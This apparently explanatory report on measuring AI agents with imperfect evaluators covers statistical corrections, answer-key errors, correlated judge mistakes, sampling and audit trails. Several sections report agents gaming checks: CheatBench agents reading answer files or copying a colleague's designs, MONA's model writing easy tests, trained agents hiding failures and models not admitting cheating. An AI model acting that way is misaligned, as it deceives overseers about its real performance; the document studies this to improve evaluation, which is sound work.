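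In the shop, the result the evaluator saw was what the customer wanted, so seeing it helped. In the loan task, however, the score was highest for decisions based on nationality, which the task forbade, so letting approval depend on the score pushed the model harder towards the wrong goal. Hindsight therefore seems the better choice when the visible result is close to the intended outcome and the agent can't easily fake it. Judging the step in advance is safer when the agent controls the record or the result leaves out something important.

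The two can also disagree about the same action. At least until there are enough cases for luck to average out, feedback on results punishes a careful agent when a sensible step happens to turn out badly. It also rewards a careless agent that gets lucky, like the one that cancels a booking without checking the fare.

### Giving the evaluator an assistant

The last remedy gives the evaluator help without changing when the evaluation happens. An AI assistant could search a long transcript, run a program or look for mistakes in a summary. In some proposals, people train the next generation of assistants with help from the current one. In others, two systems argue opposite sides and a person decides between them.

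Having an assistant point out flaws is promising because checking a flaw is often much easier than finding it, so the evaluator doesn't need to trust the assistant. Most of the judges in Im's study still approved forbidden changes when they had the whole policy in front of them. An assistant might have pointed to the one clause that ruled out the cancellation, and the judge could have compared that clause with the booking.

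A drop in false approvals isn't enough to show that an assistant helps, because the assistant can also talk the evaluator out of correct approvals. The evaluator in the earlier example approves 12 of 60 failures and 38 of 40 successes. If an assistant exposes 9 of those 12 failures but also raises convincing objections to 4 of the 38 successes, the share of approvals that are wrong falls from 24% to 8% (3 of 37), while the false rejection rate rises from 5% to 15%. Measuring both effects requires comparing the assisted verdicts with correct labels that neither the assistant nor the evaluator has seen.

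In the programming experiment in *MONA*, the evaluator relied on tests that the model had written, so the model was in effect helping to evaluate its own work. The researchers compared the results with those from better tests that the model never saw. With ordinary training, the model's tests made its programs look better than they were. Each test was correct, so a person checking them one by one would have found nothing wrong. This is an extreme case, because the model gained directly from a favourable verdict. A separate assistant rewarded for finding real faults would not have had that reason to write easy tests.

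Even an independent and well-informed assistant can mislead an overseer who asks it the wrong question. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer in the loan task who asks a prediction market how well each summary will score. The traders notice the nationality hidden in a summary's tone, but they were asked only about the score, so they correctly predict that it will be high. The overseer then approves the summary, unknowingly rewarding the trick.

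The remaining objection is that the evaluator can't check some of the assistant's claims. If the assistant says the diamond is still on the pedestal, and the camera is the evaluator's only other source, the assistant is in the same position as the vault's reporter. Its developers can train it on cases where they know the answer, but its score on those cases won't show whether it reports what it has worked out or what the evaluator would believe.

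## How far does the comparison with measurement error hold?

Better feedback and a helpful assistant are both meant to make an evaluator's verdicts more accurate. An easier option is to leave the evaluator as it is, estimate how often it errs, and correct the totals. Epidemiologists have done this for decades with screening tests, which miss some sick people and wrongly flag some healthy ones. The method also works for AI evaluation, but it needs error rates that apply to the system being judged.

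### Correcting the pass rate

An evaluator approves successes that it recognises and failures that it mistakes for successes. If *p* is the true success rate, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false approval rate, the pass rate *q* that the team observes is, on average,

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

For the evaluator and agent in the earlier table, r = 0.05, a = 0.20 and p = 0.40, so q = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50.

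To work backwards, rearrange the formula as q = a + p(1 − r − a), then subtract *a* and divide:

p = (q − a) / (1 − r − a).

Here that gives (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.40, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges.

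The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the difference between how often the evaluator approves successes (95%) and how often it approves failures (20%).

The observed pass rate can be too high or too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true success rate p equals a/(a + r), which is 80% for this evaluator. The evaluator overrates agents below that level and underrates those above it. For example, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs would get a pass rate of 87.5%.

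### How certain is the corrected figure?

*Random error* comes from chance, such as which tasks were in the test, and shrinks with more runs. *Systematic error* shifts the result in the same direction no matter how many runs there are. After 100 runs, the 95% interval around a pass rate of 50% is roughly 40% to 60%, so the true rate of 40% is still barely plausible. After 10,000 runs, the interval is 49% to 51%, and the team is very confident in a rate that is 10 points too high.

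The correction removes the systematic error if the team knows *a* and *r*. In practice, the team has to estimate them from runs whose outcomes someone has checked, and these estimates are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the interval. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + p²r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − r − a)²,

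where *n* is the number of runs the evaluator judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of failures and successes that someone checked separately. For the example above, with 60% of the checked runs being failures, the formula gives these intervals:

| Runs judged | Runs checked to estimate the error rates | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None needed (error rates known exactly) | 27% to 53% |
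| 100 | 100 | 24% to 56% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 31% to 49% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 37% to 43% |

A model judge can easily score thousands more runs, but with only 100 checked runs, the interval never gets narrower than the one in the third row.

In their example, Lee and colleagues find that about 200 checked answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when a = 0.30, r = 0.10 and the judge passes 30% of a very large set of answers. This case is favourable because a judge with those error rates would pass 30% of the answers even if all of them were wrong, so the corrected rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. At a pass rate of 50%, the formula above requires nearly 900 checked answers for the same width.

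Weak judges are much harder to correct because their verdicts contain little information about success. The airline judge in Im's study approved successes only slightly more often than failures, so its J was about 0.05. The correction divides by J, so a one-point error in the pass rate moves the corrected success rate by 20 points.

### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmarks with an answer key also have measurement error, because the key can be wrong. FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, shows how many errors can go unnoticed. Its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty because of an ambiguous statement, a wrong answer or a bad checking script. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only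 2%.

In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Since 338 problems remain, the original set had 350, and errors affected 42% of them, six times the first estimate of the error rate.

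According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all the models' scores rose after the correction, but their rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors affected the models about equally. Most FrontierMath answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer key by luck. An error in the key therefore mostly causes correct answers to be rejected, whichever model gives them.

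The errors did more damage to claims about the limits of what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time would solve fewer than 70% of the problems even with repeated attempts. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach. But 42% of the problems had errors, so some of that 20% may have seemed out of reach only because correct answers were marked wrong. When the corrected version came out, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set. It was a newer and stronger model, so its score doesn't show how much the errors had lowered the earlier estimate.

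Studies of older benchmarks found lower error rates. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Gema and colleagues later estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that about 6.5% of questions in MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, contained errors. FrontierMath's rate is closer to those OpenAI found in its audits of SWE-bench tasks. Perhaps harder tasks have more errors because fewer people can check them, but these few benchmarks aren't enough to establish that.

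The test setup also affects scores. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath under Epoch AI's usual limit on the amount of text it could process and produce, and 29% with ten times the limit. It had hit the original limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of the four-point difference may be luck. Epoch AI also meant to run GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to "high", but a bug set it to "medium". On the usual setup, scores at the two settings differ by two points.

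### A correct score for the wrong thing

Even a perfect answer key doesn't establish what the score measures. Social scientists call something that can't be measured directly, such as intelligence, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, even if the key is right and every response was marked correctly.

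Rogan and Gladen's correction can't fix a check that tests for the wrong property. It estimates *p*, the share of runs that meet the standard applied by the people who check a sample. If that standard differs from the intended outcome, the correction still gives a better estimate of *p*, but not of how many runs achieved the outcome.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most hadn't dealt with random error, the easiest kind to handle.

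*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that comparing benchmarks can provide evidence of validity. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called *convergent validity*. Their scores should also be less closely related to scores on benchmarks for other abilities, which is called *discriminant validity*. But scores can also agree because the benchmarks share a flaw. For example, if two benchmarks both leave the answers where an agent can find them, both will favour agents that look for them.

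### When error rates differ between systems

The correction treats successes and failures separately, so it still works if the checked runs contain a different mix of the two from the runs being judged. Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage over other methods. It also suggests measuring *a* and *r* once and using them for every system, but that works only if the evaluator's verdict depends on whether a run succeeded and not on which system produced it.

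Suppose system B is slightly better than system A, and its failures are easier to spot:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 45% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% |
| False approval rate | 20% | 5% |
| Observed pass rate | 50% | 45.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 40% | 34% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 40% | 45% |

B succeeds more often but has the lower pass rate, because the evaluator wrongly approves 12% of all of A's runs and less than 3% of B's. A would still have the higher pass rate with a smaller difference in false approval rates, as long as its own false approval rate exceeded 12.5%.

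Correcting both systems' pass rates with A's error rates makes the mistake worse, increasing A's apparent lead from 4.5 points to 6. A correction that uses the same error rates for both systems divides the gap between their pass rates by J, so it cannot reverse their ranking unless J is negative.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but one model judge put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 points behind, because both judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it widened these false deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the 95% intervals still excluded the true difference.

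Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the results were too uncertain to be very informative. For the first judge, the interval ran from Gemma trailing by 64 points to Gemma leading by 53, because that judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09. Another method, PPI++, starts from the average of each model's checked answers and uses the judge only to refine it. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true lead.

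On mathematics questions, the two models were almost exactly tied, and the judges' J values did not differ significantly between them. The uncorrected verdicts still put Gemma about four points behind, and the intervals excluded a tie. When systems are this close, a small difference in how the evaluator treats them can decide the ranking.

### Agents that take the shortcut

An evaluator may also make more mistakes about one agent because that agent is more willing to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult tasks with opportunities to cheat. In one task, set as part of a competition, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Trying to read that file counts as cheating, but noticing the clue doesn't.

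Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Each rate is an average over ten kinds of task, one of which measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views rather than how often it cheats. An agent's behaviour could also vary widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra tried to cheat in 90% of mathematical research runs but never in a drawing competition.

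Suppose two agents can each solve 40% of a set of tasks honestly, but the answers are in a file and the evaluator checks only the final answer. If one agent copies the answer in 10% of the tasks it can't solve, it scores 46%. If the other does so in 80% of them, it scores 88%. A ranking based on these scores would put the second agent far ahead, even though both can solve the same share of tasks unaided.

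CheatBench counts attempts to cheat, including unsuccessful ones, and doesn't report how often an evaluator would have approved the result, so it doesn't measure this effect. Phan and colleagues also planted the opportunities to cheat, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But the results do show that systems differ a lot in how often they try to cheat. Since cheating can cause false approvals, it is risky to assume the same *a* for all of them.

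A model's cheating rate also varies with its software and prompt. Averaged over nine kinds of task, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with its developer's own *harness* (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one. Explicit reminders not to cheat often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself.

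Asking the agents is unlikely to settle the matter. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

### Errors that respond to measurement

An evaluator's error rates can change because an agent is trying to pass, whereas a faulty bathroom scale's error doesn't depend on whether its owner wants to lose weight.

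In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, supposedly so that a manager could assess its skills. Its first seven attempts were honest, but an automatic check rejected them all. The agent then searched for a colleague's designs, wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities, and opened the file in its next action. A stricter check might therefore catch more bad designs but also give agents more reason to look for someone else's.

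Training can change the error rates much more. Suppose a team measures *a* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.05, then trains the agent on the evaluator's approvals. The agent learns to hide its errors, which raises *a* to 0.60, but it doesn't get better at the task. The pass rate rises from 50% to 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 74%. If the team corrects this with the old error rates, it gets (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 72%. The true success rate is still 40%, so the corrected figure shows a 32-point gain that didn't happen.

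If the agent learned to hide every failure, the pass rate would be 98% and the corrected rate 104%. The team would then know something was wrong, but they would get no such warning from smaller changes.

Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because the agent can use the same trick on them. The team would have to check new runs from the trained agent. Error rates can also go out of date when a team switches to a newer model. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed fewer of the planted clues than newer models did on the same tasks, and were less likely to cheat when they did notice one.

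### When a noisy evaluator still ranks correctly

People often use an evaluator only to choose between two agents, which is easier than estimating how often either one succeeds. Mishler argues in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* that an evaluator whose individual verdicts are unreliable can still choose well, because its random mistakes average out over many runs.

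This is right when the error rates are the same for both agents. The difference between their pass rates is then

q_B − q_A = (p_B − p_A)(1 − r − a).

As long as J is positive, the better agent has the higher pass rate on average. The evaluator with r = 0.05 and a = 0.20 would shrink a true lead of 5 points to 3.75. The number of runs needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the team would need almost 1.8 times as many runs as with a perfect evaluator. A judge as weak as Im's would shrink the lead to 0.25 points.

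The error rates can differ, but under Mishler's condition the evaluator must not favour the worse agent by more than the better agent's true lead. In the earlier example, the evaluator overrates A by 10 points and B by half a point, so it favours A by 9.5 points, which is more than B's true lead of 5.

Mishler also tested the argument on five tasks where a program could compute the true score. Each task had 25 agents, which differed in their prompts and models, and 50 runs per agent. The evaluators compared every pair of agents and picked the better one in 97% of pairs on a grid navigation task, 87% on the word game Wordle and 82% on one data extraction task. They were right in only 64% of pairs on another extraction task and a business management task.

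The Wordle result supports the argument particularly well. The correlation between the evaluator's score and the true score was only 0.41 across runs by the same agent, but 0.96 across the agents' averages.

These conditions were fairly favourable. Language models wrote the evaluators using training data and were instructed to match the true scores as closely as possible, which a team without an answer key can't do. The agents also weren't trained against the evaluators, which could have taught them to exploit them. Even so, the evaluators got more than a third of the pairs wrong on two of the tasks. Some of those mistakes may be due to the small number of runs, but if an evaluator systematically favoured certain agents, more runs would only make it favour them more consistently. The results come from the blog of TensorZero, a company that promotes software for improving AI agents.

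Equal error rates are most plausible for two similar versions of one agent, such as versions with slightly different prompts, when the team hasn't used the evaluator to train or select either one. They are less plausible for models from different companies, or for the same model before and after training for approval. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. He doesn't think an interval that includes zero is enough to justify using shared error rates, and his mathematics example shows why. The check also requires known outcomes for runs from every system, which is much of the work that sharing error rates was meant to avoid.

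## Can an evaluator's error rate be estimated without an answer key?

A team without an answer key might hope to estimate error rates by comparing several evaluators with each other instead of checking outcomes.

Disagreement between two evaluators sets a minimum for their combined error rate. If they give different verdicts on 30% of runs, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 30%. Agreement sets no upper limit on errors, because both evaluators can approve the same failure.

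*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that agreement among models does not, by itself, narrow the range of possible success rates. Whatever a panel's verdicts are, the panel might have given the same mix of verdicts to successes and failures. The verdicts would then contain no information about the outcomes, and the true success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Adding models or runs doesn't rule this out, and neither does assuming that the panel approves successes at least as often as failures, because equal approval rates satisfy that assumption.

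Taking a majority vote over one model's repeated verdicts has a similar problem, because it works only if the model is usually right both about items it should accept and about items it should reject. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small model that accepted 78.6% of the items it should have rejected, which a majority vote wouldn't fix.

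### Estimating errors from the verdicts

Getting further requires an assumption about how evaluators make mistakes. *Latent-class* methods treat the true outcome as a hidden category, and look for the success rate and error rates that best explain the verdicts. Dawid and Skene published a well-known version for several raters in 1979, which *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies to model judges. It works roughly like this:

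1. Guess the outcome of each run, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate each evaluator's error rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each run succeeded, which gives more weight to evaluators that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers settle.

Three evaluators can produce eight combinations of verdicts. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the success rate, and two error rates for each of the three evaluators.

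In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers use them on two populations with different rates of disease. For an AI agent, the populations could be sets of easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model judge and a test suite evaluate the same runs:

| Verdicts | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 61.2% | 31.6% |
| Only the judge approves | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Only the test suite approves | 4.8% | 6.4% |
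| Neither approves | 15.2% | 43.6% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the table contains six independent numbers. The six unknowns are the success rates *p*ₑ on easy tasks and *p*ₕ on hard tasks, and two error rates for each evaluator.

The judge's pass rate is 80% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, and the test suite's is 66% and 38%. An evaluator's pass rate changes by J times the change in the true success rate, where J is again the difference between how often it approves successes and failures. Multiplying the two changes gives

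0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084 = J₁J₂(pₑ − pₕ)².

The other clue is how often both evaluators approve the same run. If their verdicts on easy tasks were unrelated, both would approve 0.80 × 0.66 = 52.8% of runs, but they actually both approve 61.2%. If their errors are independent, the extra 8.4 points arise only because both respond to the true outcome, and they equal J₁J₂pₑ(1 − pₑ). The same calculation for hard tasks gives 12.6 points. Dividing these two results by the equation above removes the J's:

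pₑ(1 − pₑ) = (pₑ − pₕ)² and pₕ(1 − pₕ) = 1.5(pₑ − pₕ)².

The solution is pₑ = 80% and pₕ = 40%. The error rates then follow from the pass rates, without anyone having to check a run. The judge approves 20% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, while the test suite approves 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes.

The equations also have a solution with success rates of 20% and 60%, in which both evaluators approve failures more often than successes. The team has to rule this out by assumption. It must also assume that each evaluator's error rates are the same for both sets of tasks, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists as a condition. This assumption is doubtful if failures on hard tasks are harder to spot.

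The method can also need a lot of data. In simulations for a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that it took 50,000 samples to estimate the test's detection rate for infections to within about five percentage points. The number would be different for AI evaluation, where successes and failures may both be common.

### When evaluators share a blind spot

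Both methods assume that errors are independent once the truth is known. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains this assumption to mean that if you already know whether an animal is infected, the result of one test doesn't help you predict the result of the other.

Veterinary researchers don't always accept this assumption. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* added terms for shared errors because two of its four tests measured the same biological process. Four tests give 15 free frequencies and only nine basic unknowns, leaving room for some extra terms. But the researchers still had to decide which tests were likely to make mistakes together.

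Suppose three evaluators each approve 20% of failures. If they make mistakes independently, all three approve 0.2³ = 0.8% of failures. Now suppose they share a blind spot that covers 10% of failures, all of which they approve. To have the same overall false approval rate, each must approve one in nine of the other failures. If those errors are independent, all three approve

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ = 10.1% of failures.

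That is more than 12 times as many, even though each evaluator is no less accurate than before. If 40% of runs succeed and each evaluator rejects 5% of successes, the share of unanimous approvals that are wrong rises from 1.4% to 15%.

Dawid and Skene's method would count the failures in the blind spot as successes, because all three evaluators approve them. With unlimited runs from this example, it would estimate a success rate of 46% instead of 40%, and a false approval rate of 11% instead of 20%. The estimates would reproduce the frequencies of all eight combinations of the evaluators' verdicts exactly, so the team couldn't detect these errors by checking the fit.

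### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often choose the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly known relationship, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so replacing weak evaluators with strong ones may make it less plausible that their errors are independent.

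*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a legal test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These studies tested models that were answering questions, whereas *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of models meant to act as judges. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their decisions with the majority opinion of 100 people on each of 1,000 pairs.

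Kohli measured how closely the judges' errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

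All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best judge's 71.8%. Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

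People also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable answers. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and about two on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choices are more clearly defined. Kohli also found that the difficulty of the pairs explained little of the shared error, but measured difficulty mostly by human disagreement, which may miss pairs that are hard for models for other reasons. Knowing why the judges share errors would matter to someone trying to build a better panel, but a team relying on this one would still get fewer independent opinions than the panel has judges.

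### Checking a small sample

The alternative is to check some outcomes and use cheap verdicts to get more out of those checks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this by measuring the evaluator's average error on a small sample and subtracting it from the evaluator's average on a large one. For pass rates, this means

estimated success rate = pass rate on unchecked runs − average of (verdict − truth) on checked runs,

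where approvals and successes count as 1, and rejections and failures as 0.

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier examples approves 50% of 10,000 runs. The team checks another 200 runs, chosen at random, and finds 24 false approvals and 4 false rejections. The average error is (24 − 4)/200 = 0.10, so the estimated success rate is 40%. The 95% interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.13/200 + 0.25/10,000) = 0.40 ± 0.051.

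Here 0.13 is the variance of the errors and 0.25 is the variance of the verdicts. The table compares the result with other ways to use the same data.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Checked runs only | 33.2% to 46.8% |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 33.6% to 46.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 34.9% to 45.1% |
| PPI++ | 35.3% to 44.7% |

PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the evaluator's verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than Rogan and Gladen's correction. Without the evaluator, the team would need to check about 425 runs to get an interval as narrow as the PPI++ one, so the 10,000 verdicts save about 225 checks.

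This saving is useful but modest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of checks by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller. The evaluator in the example saves slightly more than half because it judges 86% of runs correctly, while the agent succeeds in only 40%.

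Poor judges may not help at all. With error rates like those of the airline judge in Im's study, ordinary prediction-powered inference would give a slightly wider interval than the checked runs alone. PPI++ would give the judge's verdicts little weight.

The method requires the checked runs to be a random sample of the runs the team wants to know about, but it doesn't require an accurate judge or evaluators whose errors are independent. If the team checks only the runs that look suspicious, the estimated average error will probably be wrong. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends selecting each run for checking with a known probability, which lets a team check some kinds of runs more often and correct for the uneven sampling. As with Rogan and Gladen's correction, the checkers' mistakes carry over into the estimate.

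### Planting known failures

A team can also create cases whose outcomes it already knows. For example, it could take successful airline runs, remove a refund from the final database, and see how often the evaluator still approves them. This takes little work because nobody has to investigate the outcomes, and it can provide many examples of a failure that rarely occurs naturally.

The result applies only to the kinds of failure that the team plants. Suppose the evaluator approves 4% of runs with a missing refund and 92% of runs with a forbidden cancellation. If the team plants equal numbers of each, the evaluator approves 48% of the planted failures, but this average depends on the mix of cases the team chose.

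Suppose 70% of the agent's real failures are missing refunds, 20% are forbidden cancellations and 10% are something nobody thought to plant. The overall false approval rate is then

0.70 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.10 × x = 0.212 + 0.10x,

where *x* is the unknown rate for the remaining failures. The overall rate could be anywhere from 21% to 31%. To get even this far, the team must know how common each kind of failure is, which usually means checking real runs. The planted failures also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. An agent that has learned to sound confident may produce more convincing failures than someone editing a database.

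Planted cases are still useful for finding a weakness, and they may support a cautious estimate. If a team is confident that its evaluator approves at least 95% of real successes and rejects at least 80% of real failures, a pass rate of 50% means the true success rate is between 37.5% and 52.6%, according to bounds that Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive. These bounds hold even if evaluators make the same errors.

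### Testing whether the evaluator knows the rules

In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, De Wynter (2026) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, a test that needs no labelled cases. It borrows an idea from zero-knowledge proofs, in which someone answers challenges to show that they know a secret without revealing it.

The evaluator labels an item, then produces a similar item that should have the same label. A verifier randomly picks one of two challenges. One checks whether the parts of the original that matter to each criterion have counterparts in the new item. The other checks whether both items get the same results on the whole list of criteria, called the *rubric*. An evaluator might prepare an item that passes one challenge, but the verifier doesn't reveal in advance which one it will use.

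De Wynter proves that an evaluator that falsely claims to know the label escapes detection over *r* rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, or about 1.6% after three rounds. The proof assumes that the true label depends only on the rubric and a rule for combining its criteria. A further result about label accuracy assumes that the evaluator falsely claims to know the label exactly when it labels an item wrongly.

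In one experiment, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. With the correct rubric, it passed the challenges for about 87% of items, and its labels were 76% accurate. When its labels had to match a different rubric, it passed them for only about 1% of items, and its accuracy was close to chance. The algorithm clearly distinguished the two situations without using an answer key.

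But an evaluator can pass the challenges and still label many items incorrectly. In another experiment, a simple decision tree passed for every item in a set of binary strings, although only 62% of its labels were right. De Wynter suggests that a high success rate with low accuracy indicates an uninformed evaluator, but a team without labels couldn't measure accuracy.

The test also can't show that the rubric is missing something. De Wynter acknowledges that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". If the airline's rubric said only that the agent should be polite and carry out the customer's request, a judge could pass every challenge and still approve forbidden cancellations.

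### Comparing with the process being replaced

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether an evaluator is worse than its current process, not how often the evaluator is wrong. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose estimating this difference, which they call *marginal risk*. Their framework compares how consistent the two processes are, how well and efficiently they perform, and how they behave in games such as persuasion contests.

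In the paper's example, an organisation has two people score each application, and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with a language model. The case study found that the model gave consistent scores but agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. It also found signs that the new process might favour large vendors. The paper gives no figures for these findings, so it's hard to tell how much they matter.

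MARIA assumes that the existing process has a tolerable level of risk. Without that assumption, lower agreement doesn't show that the model is worse. If both human reviewers overrate polished writing, a model that ignores polish will judge more accurately but agree with them less often.

Comparison is more useful for choosing which cases to check. Suppose the old and new processes make the same yes-or-no decision on 900 of 1,000 applications. They make the same mistakes on those 900, so the organisation can compare them by checking only the 100 applications on which they disagree. If the new process is right on 60 of these and the old one on 40, the new process makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applications. The organisation still won't know whether the new process makes 40 mistakes or 400. MARIA similarly recommends reserving expensive checks for critical cases where people and the model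 disagree.

### What everyone misses

In one of the airline runs described earlier, the agent rebooked a customer on the right flight but told him the wrong departure time. Suppose every available evaluator, including the people who check the sample, looks only at the booking. They all approve the run, so the latent-class estimate counts it as a success. Prediction-powered inference makes no correction for it, because the checkers also recorded a success. Nobody plants a case like it, because nobody has thought of this way to fail. The rubric doesn't mention departure times, and the old process makes the same decision as the new one.

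The data would look the same whether the agent had given 1% or 30% of customers the wrong time. To find out, someone would have to compare the agent's messages with the flight schedule, or ask the customers when they thought their flights left.

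## What can an audit trail show that the verdict cannot?

Comparing the agent's messages with the flight schedule would show how many customers had been given the wrong departure time, but only if the airline had kept both. An *audit trail* is the stored record of how an agent produced a result. *Inspection* means examining that record, or the world itself, after the verdict to test whether it was right.

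### What to keep, and who should write it

A transcript is rarely enough, as the airline case showed. A fuller record would have these parts:

| Part of the record | Who should write it | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, with their times | The software that runs the agent | Did the agent look up the fare before cancelling? |
| Tool outputs, as the agent received them | The software that runs the agent | Did the agent see the error message? |
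| Changes of state | The database or application | Does the reservation still exist? |
| Files the agent produced | The software that runs the agent, which copies them at the end | Would the work pass if someone graded it again? |
| Grading code and any stored answer | Whoever runs the evaluation | What did the evaluator check? |
| Versions and settings of the model, tools and prompts | Whoever runs the evaluation | Could someone repeat the run under the same conditions? |
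| Messages and reasoning | The agent | What did the agent claim? |

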